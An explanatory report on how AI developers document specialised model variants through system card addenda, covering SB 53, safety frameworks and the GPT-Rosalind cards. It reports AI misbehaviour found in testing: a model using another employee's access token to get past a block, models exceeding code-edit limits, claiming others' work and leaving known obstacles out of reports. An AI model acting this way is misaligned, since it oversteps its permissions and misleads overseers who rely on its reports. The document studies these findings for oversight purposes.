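# System card addenda and safety disclosure for specialized versions of frontier AI models

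## System cards, model variants and the documents that link them

A system card is a report an AI developer publishes about a model, usually at release. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and what protections surround it. Some developers call it a model card. Researchers also study the cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares five cards from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, with others from OpenAI and Google to assess the openness of the reporting rather than the models.

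Developers of large general models often release other versions derived from them, such as one for programmers, one for security teams, or one that runs longer before answering. Each is a variant, a version that differs from a documented parent model in its training, computing effort, tools, safeguards or permitted users. For many variants, the developer writes an addendum instead of a second full card. An addendum is a shorter document that adds to an existing card and relies on it for the rest. It does so through inheritance claims, which are statements that a finding about the parent also holds for the variant. Developers support some of these claims with tests but offer no evidence for others. How much evidence a claim needs depends on the kind of finding and on how the developer made the variant.

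### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released machine learning model come with a one- to two-page record. The proposal was a response to uneven performance. Commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and their documentation did not warn buyers. The proposed card has nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data and results broken down by demographic group, and the paper includes two sample cards, for a smile detector and a toxic comment classifier. The "model details" section covers which version of the model the card describes and how that version differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match known bugs to the right version.

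OpenAI adopted the broader name "system card". In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a voluntary international questionnaire, the company listed twelve such documents, starting with the one for the image generator DALL-E 2. The twelfth was an addendum on image generation in GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that it typically publishes cards for significant releases that advance the frontier of capability or bring new risks, so the company decides which variants qualify. Anthropic's list of documents switches from a "model card" for Claude 3, with an addendum for Claude 3.5, to "system cards" from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onwards.

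System cards have since grown well beyond one or two pages. Anthropic's June 2026 card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The next card in that line, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers seven areas of evaluation: catastrophic risk under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), alignment, the welfare of the model itself, and capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published safety framework, which sets risk thresholds and the measures each one requires. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, calls for adequate safeguards before release when a model reaches its High threshold, and before any further development when a model reaches its Critical threshold.

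System cards from late 2026 also keep changing after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a change log and a seven-point summary, which OpenAI also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). Within four weeks of release on 3 September, OpenAI had revised the alignment section, corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and added two appendices on other products. Anthropic made similar corrections to its June card, including one on 25 June that changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report. Anyone who cites a card, or writes an addendum that relies on one, needs to know which dated version is meant.

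### Capability findings, alignment findings and safeguards

Cards mix statements of three sorts, and a change to a model need not affect all of them.

A capability finding describes what a model can do when testers try to elicit its best performance, though they may not fully succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompting, extra training or different tools could improve performance.

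An alignment finding concerns what a model tends to do, such as deceive, exceed its instructions or game a test, and testers look for this behaviour across many situations. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran about 2,900 sessions in which an investigator model probed Mythos 5 in simulated scenarios. The investigator was a version of an older Claude model in about half of the sessions and Mythos 5 itself in the rest. In one scenario, Mythos 5 was blocked from submitting a code change and found another employee's access token. It used the token after noting in its reasoning that doing so was "ethically questionable". Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores reflect the choice of scenarios as much as the level of concern, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

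Safeguards are measures that limit harm: training a model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, monitoring, sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and checks on who gets access. Only the refusal training changes the model itself.

The two models in Anthropic's June card show why the distinction matters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with added classifiers that detect requests about hacking, among other topics, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On hacking tasks, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as exploit development. The classifiers are safeguards, and adding them changed neither the underlying model's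 abilities nor its inclination to lie. Anyone who got past them could still use the hacking ability in Fable 5's weights.

In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic says that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" to Mythos 5's because the two share an underlying model. This argument is sound for the weights but less complete for the product customers use, which adds classifiers and can switch to another model. The main alignment assessment tested Mythos 5 without these safeguards and, as Anthropic acknowledges in the system card, did not capture their effect. The company therefore ran a lighter check of roughly 440 sessions with the safeguards on, restricted to attempts at misuse. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 overall, and in more than half of the conversations Opus 4.8 gave some of the answers.

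### Four ways to make a variant

The most thorough way to specialize a model is to train it further, which changes its weights, so every earlier finding about it may no longer hold. OpenAI made codex-1, the model behind its first Codex coding agent, by training its reasoning model o3 further on real programming tasks. Such training can change a model's behavior considerably. In OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the rate at which the agent correctly admitted it could not complete a task rose from 0.15 to 0.85 on synthetic examples after training aimed at this behavior. OpenAI judged the model's capability profile to be substantially unchanged.

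A developer can also create a variant by keeping the same weights and using more computation for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could affect the results. Pro scored higher on some of these tests, including a biochemistry test where it reached 39.26% against 32.32% for GPT-5.5. On questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.5 had fallen short of that baseline once OpenAI excluded refusals.

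Reasoning effort also affects how to read the parent model's own figures. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment, because most use happens there, and capability at the highest, to find the upper bound. Each choice is reasonable, but it means that safety and capability figures in the same document can describe different configurations. For a variant that always runs at high effort, the parent's figures cover capability better than safety behaviour.

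A third way to create a variant is to keep the same weights and change the safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers often combine this with trusted access, which means releasing a version, usually one that refuses less, only to vetted users. The fourth way is to give the same model new tools. OpenAI did this with "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and documented them in one of the appendices it added to Astra's system card in September 2026. An always-on agent encounters situations that do not arise in a chat window, so identical weights are weaker evidence about its behaviour than they would be for a second chat product.

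Releases often combine these methods. codex-1 had new training, but it also worked inside a cloud container without internet access, which both changed its tools and acted as a safeguard. A full card can also inherit evidence from earlier versions of the same model, before anyone has made a variant. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the model OpenAI released. The card used those results as evidence about the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the final version.

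### Full cards, addenda and lesser notices

A variant may get any of several kinds of document, or none. A full card is self-contained and can cover more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three, named Sol, Terra and Luna, with safeguards adapted to each. An addendum depends on its parent card. The eight-page addendum for codex-1 has its own tests of refusals, malware requests and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), but refers readers to the o3 card for the assessment of the most dangerous capabilities. The web page of OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* also points to the Codex addendum. An appendix, such as the one on dots, serves the same purpose as an addendum but is part of the parent card.

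A dated update reports on a changed version of a model that is already public, often under the same product name. The next level down is a line in the parent model's card. Apart from the separate tests, GPT-5.5 Pro is covered only by the sentence about strong proxies. A developer may also announce a variant in a blog post without publishing a card. The post may contain good safety claims, but it usually lacks the methods and tables a reader needs to check them. Or the developer may publish nothing about the variant's safety.

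On 24 November 2026 the "Updates" list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page showed how these forms mix in practice. It had eight entries:

- a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images
- system cards for GPT-6 Cyber, ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1
- an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6
- an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, for GPT-6.1 Terra
- an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card, with the subtitle "October 29, 2026 Update"
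- an October 2026 update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

Half of the entries were addenda or updates. The titles are a poor guide to how much testing was done, so a reader has to open each document to see what OpenAI tested. GPT-6 Cyber has a system card, although its name suggests a specialised model, while GPT-6.1 Terra has an addendum despite its new version number. One of the Luna documents is both an addendum and an update. Its title also refers to a Luna system card, although Luna's safety information had appeared in September as an appendix to the card for Astra.

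### Five grades of evidence

An inheritance claim can have one of five grades of evidence. It is *measured* if the developer tested the variant itself and published the figures. It is *reported* if the developer states the result of such a test without figures. It is *reasoned* if the developer cites no test but gives a reason, such as that parent and variant share the same weights. It is *asserted* if the developer offers neither. The record is *silent* if the developer does not mention the matter.

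Each claim is graded separately, because one document can make several. In the codex-1 addendum, the claim that the model refuses harmful requests about as well as its parent, o3, is measured, because a table gives refusal scores for both. The claim that its coding ability stayed close to o3's is only reported, because OpenAI cites similar performance on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, but gives no scores in the addendum. The claim about capabilities that coding tests do not cover, such as help with biological weapons, is reasoned, because it rests on the argument that the extra training data emphasised coding style, usability and safety.

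A claim with a low grade may still be true. Identical weights are a strong reason to expect identical capability at the same effort and with the same tools, so a developer who assumes this without a new test will often be right. A measured claim covers only the configuration the developer tested. GPT-5.5 Pro's biochemistry score is good evidence of its knowledge of biochemistry, but no evidence of whether it is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to ignore a user's instructions.

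## When a changed model needs its own safety report

A developer that modifies a model has to decide whether to reassess it and whether to publish a report on it. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required a report for some modified models, but it leaves large developers to work out which changes are big enough to count. Whether a report is required therefore depends largely on the wording of the developers' own safety frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and the dispute depended on a few lines in OpenAI's framework.

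### California's rule for modified models

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier models". The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer's variant of a model above the threshold is therefore also above it, however little training is added. An outside company that fine-tunes someone else's model seems not to be covered, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

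A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The act sets no minimum number of users and makes no exception for vetted customers, but it exempts access given mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model.

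Most frontier developers need only report a way to contact them, the release date, and the model's languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers, those with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

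These requirements leave plenty of room for inherited findings. The act requires developers to summarize the assessments their own frameworks prescribe, but it prescribes no tests itself. If the framework allows a developer to rely on the parent model's results, a card with only a *reasoned* claim about biological risk could comply. Many alignment findings fall outside the act. For example, a developer need not report that a coding agent lies about whether its tests passed, unless this bears on catastrophic risk.

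SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so nobody has to define the phrase for them. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but it doesn't have to recommend a definition of "substantially modified".

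Legislators also removed some outside checks from the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Attorney General can still sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Liability for breaking a framework gives developers a reason to promise little in it, because a company that sets a high bar for "substantially modified" and keeps to it runs less legal risk than one that commits to testing every variant.

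### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 ties the public report to deployment, so a variant that only the developer's own staff use does not need one. A large developer must still describe in its framework how it reviews risk before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages the risk that such a model will get around oversight. The act does not define "extensively." The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

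These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, according to AGORA's text. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, with the information anonymised and aggregated. Employees who work on such risks are protected from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the Attorney General. Otherwise, the public learns about internal models largely from what companies choose to disclose.

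*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published voluntarily in July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model. It then used the failures to build new evaluations. A rule that applies only from public release would not have required OpenAI to report any of this publicly.

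### OpenAI's two frameworks

The test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not depend on whether a model is new. It asks whether a release, new or updated, has a "plausible chance" of crossing a capability threshold when no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks at that level. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that sets out how a deployment could cause severe harm and how well the protections work. OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

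- every frontier model it plans to release
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents used only internally
- a significant change in deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
- an incremental update or distilled model (a model trained to imitate another) with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

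The last example is circular, because an unexpected jump in capability is what brings an update under the framework, but a developer can hardly know about the jump until it has tested the update. Under a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This presumption does not cover variants of parents that have already reached High.

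OpenAI runs automated tests on a covered model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can recommend safeguards, ask for deeper testing or conclude that the model has not reached a threshold. It also decides whether the framework applies when that is unclear. OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", which it does not define, so a variant could go through the whole process without any public document.

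On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document aimed at regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. For models subject to the EU act, OpenAI says it will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

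OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2 of the Code. The last exception in effect gives developers an official way to make an inheritance claim. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, covered similarly safe models in the risk assessment section of a sample framework for the Code.

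OpenAI says it may run lighter tests between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model, to check whether a report needs updating. These tests would help with the circularity in the older framework, but OpenAI does not commit to running them. The document also gives no criterion for when a model is "substantially modified", although SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides this. The provisions on updates come closest to providing one, but OpenAI limits the main provisions to models subject to EU law.

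### Anthropic and other developers

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic calls this plan its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". This phrase matches the wording in SB 53, and neither text defines it.

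Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. As described, these reports cover a variant once it is deployed, whether or not anyone regards it as new. But a company-wide report can cover a variant that was never tested separately, so readers cannot judge the strength of the evidence from coverage alone.

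METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own criteria for what makes a modification substantial, so two companies could make the same change to similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to report it.

### A biology model for fifty laboratories

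Suppose a large developer trains its flagship model on biology for a few more weeks and offers the new version to 50 vetted laboratories. The flagship exceeds SB 53's computing threshold, and the developer already treats it as High capability in biology, as OpenAI does with its GPT-5 models.

Under SB 53 the new version is a frontier model, because its computing total includes the flagship's, and giving it to the laboratories for their research counts as deployment. A few weeks of training would hardly make a general model narrow, though the developer might argue that a biology model is no longer "designed for generality of output", as the act's definition requires. The remaining question is whether the new version is "substantially modified". The change is tiny in computing power but could be large in what the model can do in biology, and the act doesn't indicate which measure to use. If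 the change does count, the developer must publish a report by the day the first laboratory gets access.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High capability in biology mainly by whether a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. One way for a model to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Extra biology training for professional laboratories therefore bears more on Critical than on High, and the flagship's existing Safeguards Report would cover only High. If the new version has a "plausible chance" of reaching Critical, the developer must assess it afresh. The framework does not put a number on "plausible", and how the developer interprets the word matters because OpenAI's policy at Critical is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

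Vetting the laboratories would not remove the need for that assessment. The framework treats trusted access as one possible safeguard against malicious users, so vetting is relevant to whether the release is safe enough, not to what the model can do. Having only 50 laboratories as customers could still affect disclosure, since the release may not count as a "major deployment".

OpenAI's provisions for the EU list further training that materially changes capability as a reason to update the existing report. The developer would therefore revise the flagship's report, whereas California would require a report by release day. The developer could also claim that the new version is similarly safe, but that would be hard to defend for biological risk without tests, since the training was meant to make the model better at biology. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report would cover the model along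 with everything else the company has deployed, but the model would not necessarily get a separate card.

These answers would change if the facts were slightly different. If the laboratories' main task is to evaluate the model, SB 53 does not count their access as deployment. Many early-access programmes combine evaluation with ordinary use, however, and the act gives no method for identifying the "primary purpose". If only the developer's own biologists use the model, the developer no longer needs to publish a report but must still submit the confidential summaries. If the laboratories do the extra training themselves, they are probably not frontier developers. OpenAI's framework would then put the burden on the company that allowed the fine-tuning, if its existing reports no longer reasonably applied to the changed model.

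### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026) reported a solid advance over rival coding systems and unprecedented cybersecurity risks in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the indicative thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

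OpenAI published the card on the day of release, and the dispute was over what the High label required OpenAI to do inside the company. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the protections against misalignment that its own framework required. Misalignment here means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that SB 53 had made the framework's commitments legally binding.

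The disputed passage is in the Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds. For a model at High in cybersecurity, the column of required safeguards calls for High-standard protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. But in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI explains that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

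In a note in the card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. This reading has some support, since the danger described in the risk column does depend on autonomy. But it is a strained reading of the requirement, because it moves a condition from the explanation of a risk into a separate list of duties. In a different table, the framework's entry on long-range autonomy lists, as a "potential response", a misalignment safeguards report for models at High or Critical in any category. That could mean all such models or only the autonomous ones, so it does not settle the question.

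OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that it monitored internal use of its Codex models only after the fact, and that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the stricter reading was correct, by OpenAI's own account this part of its protection fell short.

The looser reading also depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of such autonomy but also no robust way to measure it, and had relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The claim is *reported*, since OpenAI gave no figures and the tests were not designed to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that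 OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The earlier model's results do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability either. But OpenAI took its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason to do without the extra safeguards, though it had responded to uncertainty about cyber capability with caution.

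The Midas Project argued that, even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company chooses its own safety plan, may change it, and must follow it and describe it honestly. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

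SB 53 protects a company that makes a false statement in good faith if the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. In AGORA's text, that protection does not extend to a failure to follow the framework. If OpenAI was sincere about what it had meant, it might therefore be able to defend itself against a charge of misleading the public, but not against the charge that it broke its own rules. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case. On 10 February 2026, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

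In the card, OpenAI had promised to state its intended meaning explicitly in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Six months later it was still preparing the next version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then the Frontier Governance Framework had become OpenAI's official document under SB 53. It repeats the definition of High cyber capability almost word for word, as the second of three risk tiers, but does not require misalignment safeguards for that tier. OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices, which leaves some room to argue that California can still enforce the Preparedness Framework, but a new complaint based on that framework would first have to establish this.

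## The argument that a variant inherits its parent's safety findings

A developer that publishes a report on a variant still has to decide which of the parent's tests to repeat. For everything else it relies on an argument that it seldom writes out in full:

1. The developer's tests found that the parent has property X.
2. The variant differs from the parent only by change D.
3. D does not affect X.
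4. Therefore the variant has X.

X could be a limit on what the model can do, such as being unable to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, or a tendency, such as rarely lying about finished work. D could be a month of extra training or a new list of permitted users.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The evidence for the premise about the parent comes from the parent's card, and that evidence can change. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had taken the test with web search and the comparison models had not. The contents of D are a matter of record, though a developer can describe them too narrowly, for example by mentioning new training data and leaving out a classifier it switched off.

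The premise that D does not affect X, by contrast, is a prediction. Further tests of the parent would provide no evidence for it. An inheritance claim depends mostly on this premise.

For safety purposes, a weaker version is enough, that D does not make things worse by more than the available margin. A gain of a few points matters only if the parent is already just below a danger threshold.

### What would support the no-effect premise

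Identical weights strongly support applying the parent's capability findings to the variant, as long as effort, tools and refusals also stay the same. After further training, the subject of the new data helps predict which capabilities have changed. A model trained on drug chemistry, for example, is unlikely to become much better at breaking into networks. But skills such as planning a long analysis carry over between fields, so a developer should also run a few benchmarks in neighbouring ones. Many of these tests run automatically, so the check takes fairly little work.

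The subject of the data is a much poorer guide to alignment. A tendency to overstate success is not tied to any subject, and a model that learns to hide gaps in its work on proteins may also hide them in its work on code. One tendency can also change while the others stay the same. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two successors to GPT-6 Astra performed much like it on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A developer can therefore best support a claim of inherited alignment by repeating the parent's alignment tests on the variant, using the kind of work its customers will give it. Failing that, the developer could point to earlier variants made in the same way whose results did not change.

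Each layer of safeguards needs to be assessed separately. Further training can weaken a model's refusals. The parent's classifier will work as before if the developer connects it to the variant and the variant's users make similar requests. Customer vetting is part of a release, not the model, so a variant cannot inherit it.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5, claim by claim

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biology, drug discovery and medical research, announced on 16 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which followed on 3 June, by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data. The ten-page *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) works as an addendum despite its title, because OpenAI relies on earlier findings about GPT-5.5 for most subjects outside biology.

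The findings on biology are *measured*. OpenAI ran parent and variant on four tests of useful research work, and the variant did better on all four, by margins from 1.2 points on long genomics analyses to 7.4 points on predicting the results of changes to laboratory protocols. It also ran six tests related to biological risk and added scores for GPT-5.5 Pro:

| Test (score in %) | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
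|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 36.4 | 37.3 | 36.73 |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 53.31 | 44.1 | 49.58 |
| Practical know-how behind biological threats | 81.1 | 78.3 | 81.67 |
| Correcting virology experiments | 51.2 | 53.7 | 55.34 |
| Picking out the one protein in five that binds | 3.13 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.64 | 13.82 | 16.5 |

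OpenAI writes that the variant meets or exceeds GPT-5.5 on every test except virology, but by OpenAI's own figures the variant scored lower on three of the six tests. Two of these gaps are trivial. The 0.18-point gap on the DNA test amounts to one prompt out of 550, and the gap on ProtocolQA to about one question out of 108. The summary is fair if "meet" allows for noise, but OpenAI gives no margins of error.

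The know-how score matters more because the variant passed the 80% expert baseline, which GPT-5.5 had narrowly missed. This had no practical effect, since OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But if a developer had rated a parent model below High because it narrowly missed the baseline, a gain of 2.8 points would have been enough to make that rating doubtful for the variant.

OpenAI "found" the variant's cybersecurity capabilities to be at or below GPT-5.5's. The word "found" implies a test, but OpenAI names none and gives no figures, so the claim is *reported*. Readers cannot tell how much weaker the variant was, if at all, or whether it was less able or just refused more of the tasks.

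For AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research itself, OpenAI relies on its assessment of GPT-5.5, which had not reached High. The claim is *reasoned*, because OpenAI argues that the added biology data were unrelated to self-improvement. This argument is decent but incomplete, since the genomics test requires a model to plan, run and correct long data analyses, much as a machine learning researcher does. The variant gained only 1.2 points on that test, so any spillover into self-improvement was probably small. OpenAI could have settled this by rerunning one or two of GPT-5.5's self-improvement tests on the variant.

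OpenAI also states that the variant's capabilities outside biology are "comparable" to GPT-5.5's, and that it has "therefore" not provided results for them. It may have run tests without publishing the results, or it may not have tested at all. The claim of comparability is *asserted*, because OpenAI mentions no test and gives no reason to expect similar capabilities. The claim that the variant inherits GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests and continues to refuse them is also *asserted*.

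The card includes no alignment tests, such as tests for deception, exceeding instructions or gaming a test, and OpenAI does not claim that GPT-5.5's alignment results carry over. To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recorded coding sessions from agents used by its staff, cut each one off partway, and had GPT-5.5 continue it with simulated tool responses. A monitoring model then rated the last turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases and severity 4 never occurred, but milder misbehaviour was slightly more common than in the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

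All three habits matter to a biologist who leaves a model to analyse a dataset overnight. Extra training on biology might have improved or worsened them. Even if it changed nothing, OpenAI's test used coding sessions, which would be indirect evidence of how the model behaves with laboratory data.

### The same safety training, with fewer refusals

In the card's introduction, OpenAI says the variant receives "the same model-level safety training" as GPT-5.5. Under the next heading, it says the variant, unlike GPT-5.5, "is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries". These statements appear to conflict because refusal training is part of safety training.

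They can be reconciled if "Outside the biological domain", which opens the sentence that says the training is the same, applies to the whole sentence. OpenAI would then be claiming that safety training is the same for every subject except biology. That is a sensible design for a research tool, because a biology model that refuses advanced questions is of little use to biologists.

But this claim is about how OpenAI trained the model, not how the model behaved afterward. The same training can have different results in models with different weights. The order of training also matters, and OpenAI does not disclose it. If the biology training came last, it could have weakened the earlier refusal training. If it came first, OpenAI applied the safety training to a model that had already changed.

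Loosening refusals in only one area is also hard. A question about helping a virus enter cells more easily could come from someone designing a gene therapy or someone planning an attack. A model that answers advanced questions has to tell the two apart partly by the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can lie about. OpenAI says it trained the variant to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable biological weapons, but it publishes no refusal rate for such requests and no results for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. OpenAI could have rerun the jailbreak test from the GPT-5.5 card on the variant.

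The missing figures matter more because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lacks the automated monitors that can block dangerous answers in real time on OpenAI's widely available flagship models. If the model wrongly answers a request, OpenAI may detect the problem and revoke access, but only after the answer has been given.

OpenAI's main protection is vetting customers. An organisation must show that it does legitimate research, has sound oversight and can control who uses the model. Vetting makes sense as a defence against malicious strangers but is weaker against a stolen account or a rogue employee, which is presumably why OpenAI also requires customers to limit access and manage insider risk. It does nothing against misalignment, because the model can still give a careful scientist at an approved company a report that leaves out a failed step.

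### GPT-Rosalind-6

OpenAI made the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, differently. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) appeared on 30 October. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae reports, and OpenAI added no training data or fine-tuning. It differs from Astra only in what it will answer and who can use it.

This removes several of the June card's weaknesses. OpenAI now gives a reason for claiming that other capabilities match the parent's. Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which shared a paragraph in June, have their own headings. In cybersecurity, OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical, as it does Astra. A developer needs less evidence to inherit a severe rating than a reassuring one, because a mistakenly severe rating leads to some unnecessary safeguards rather than an unaddressed danger.

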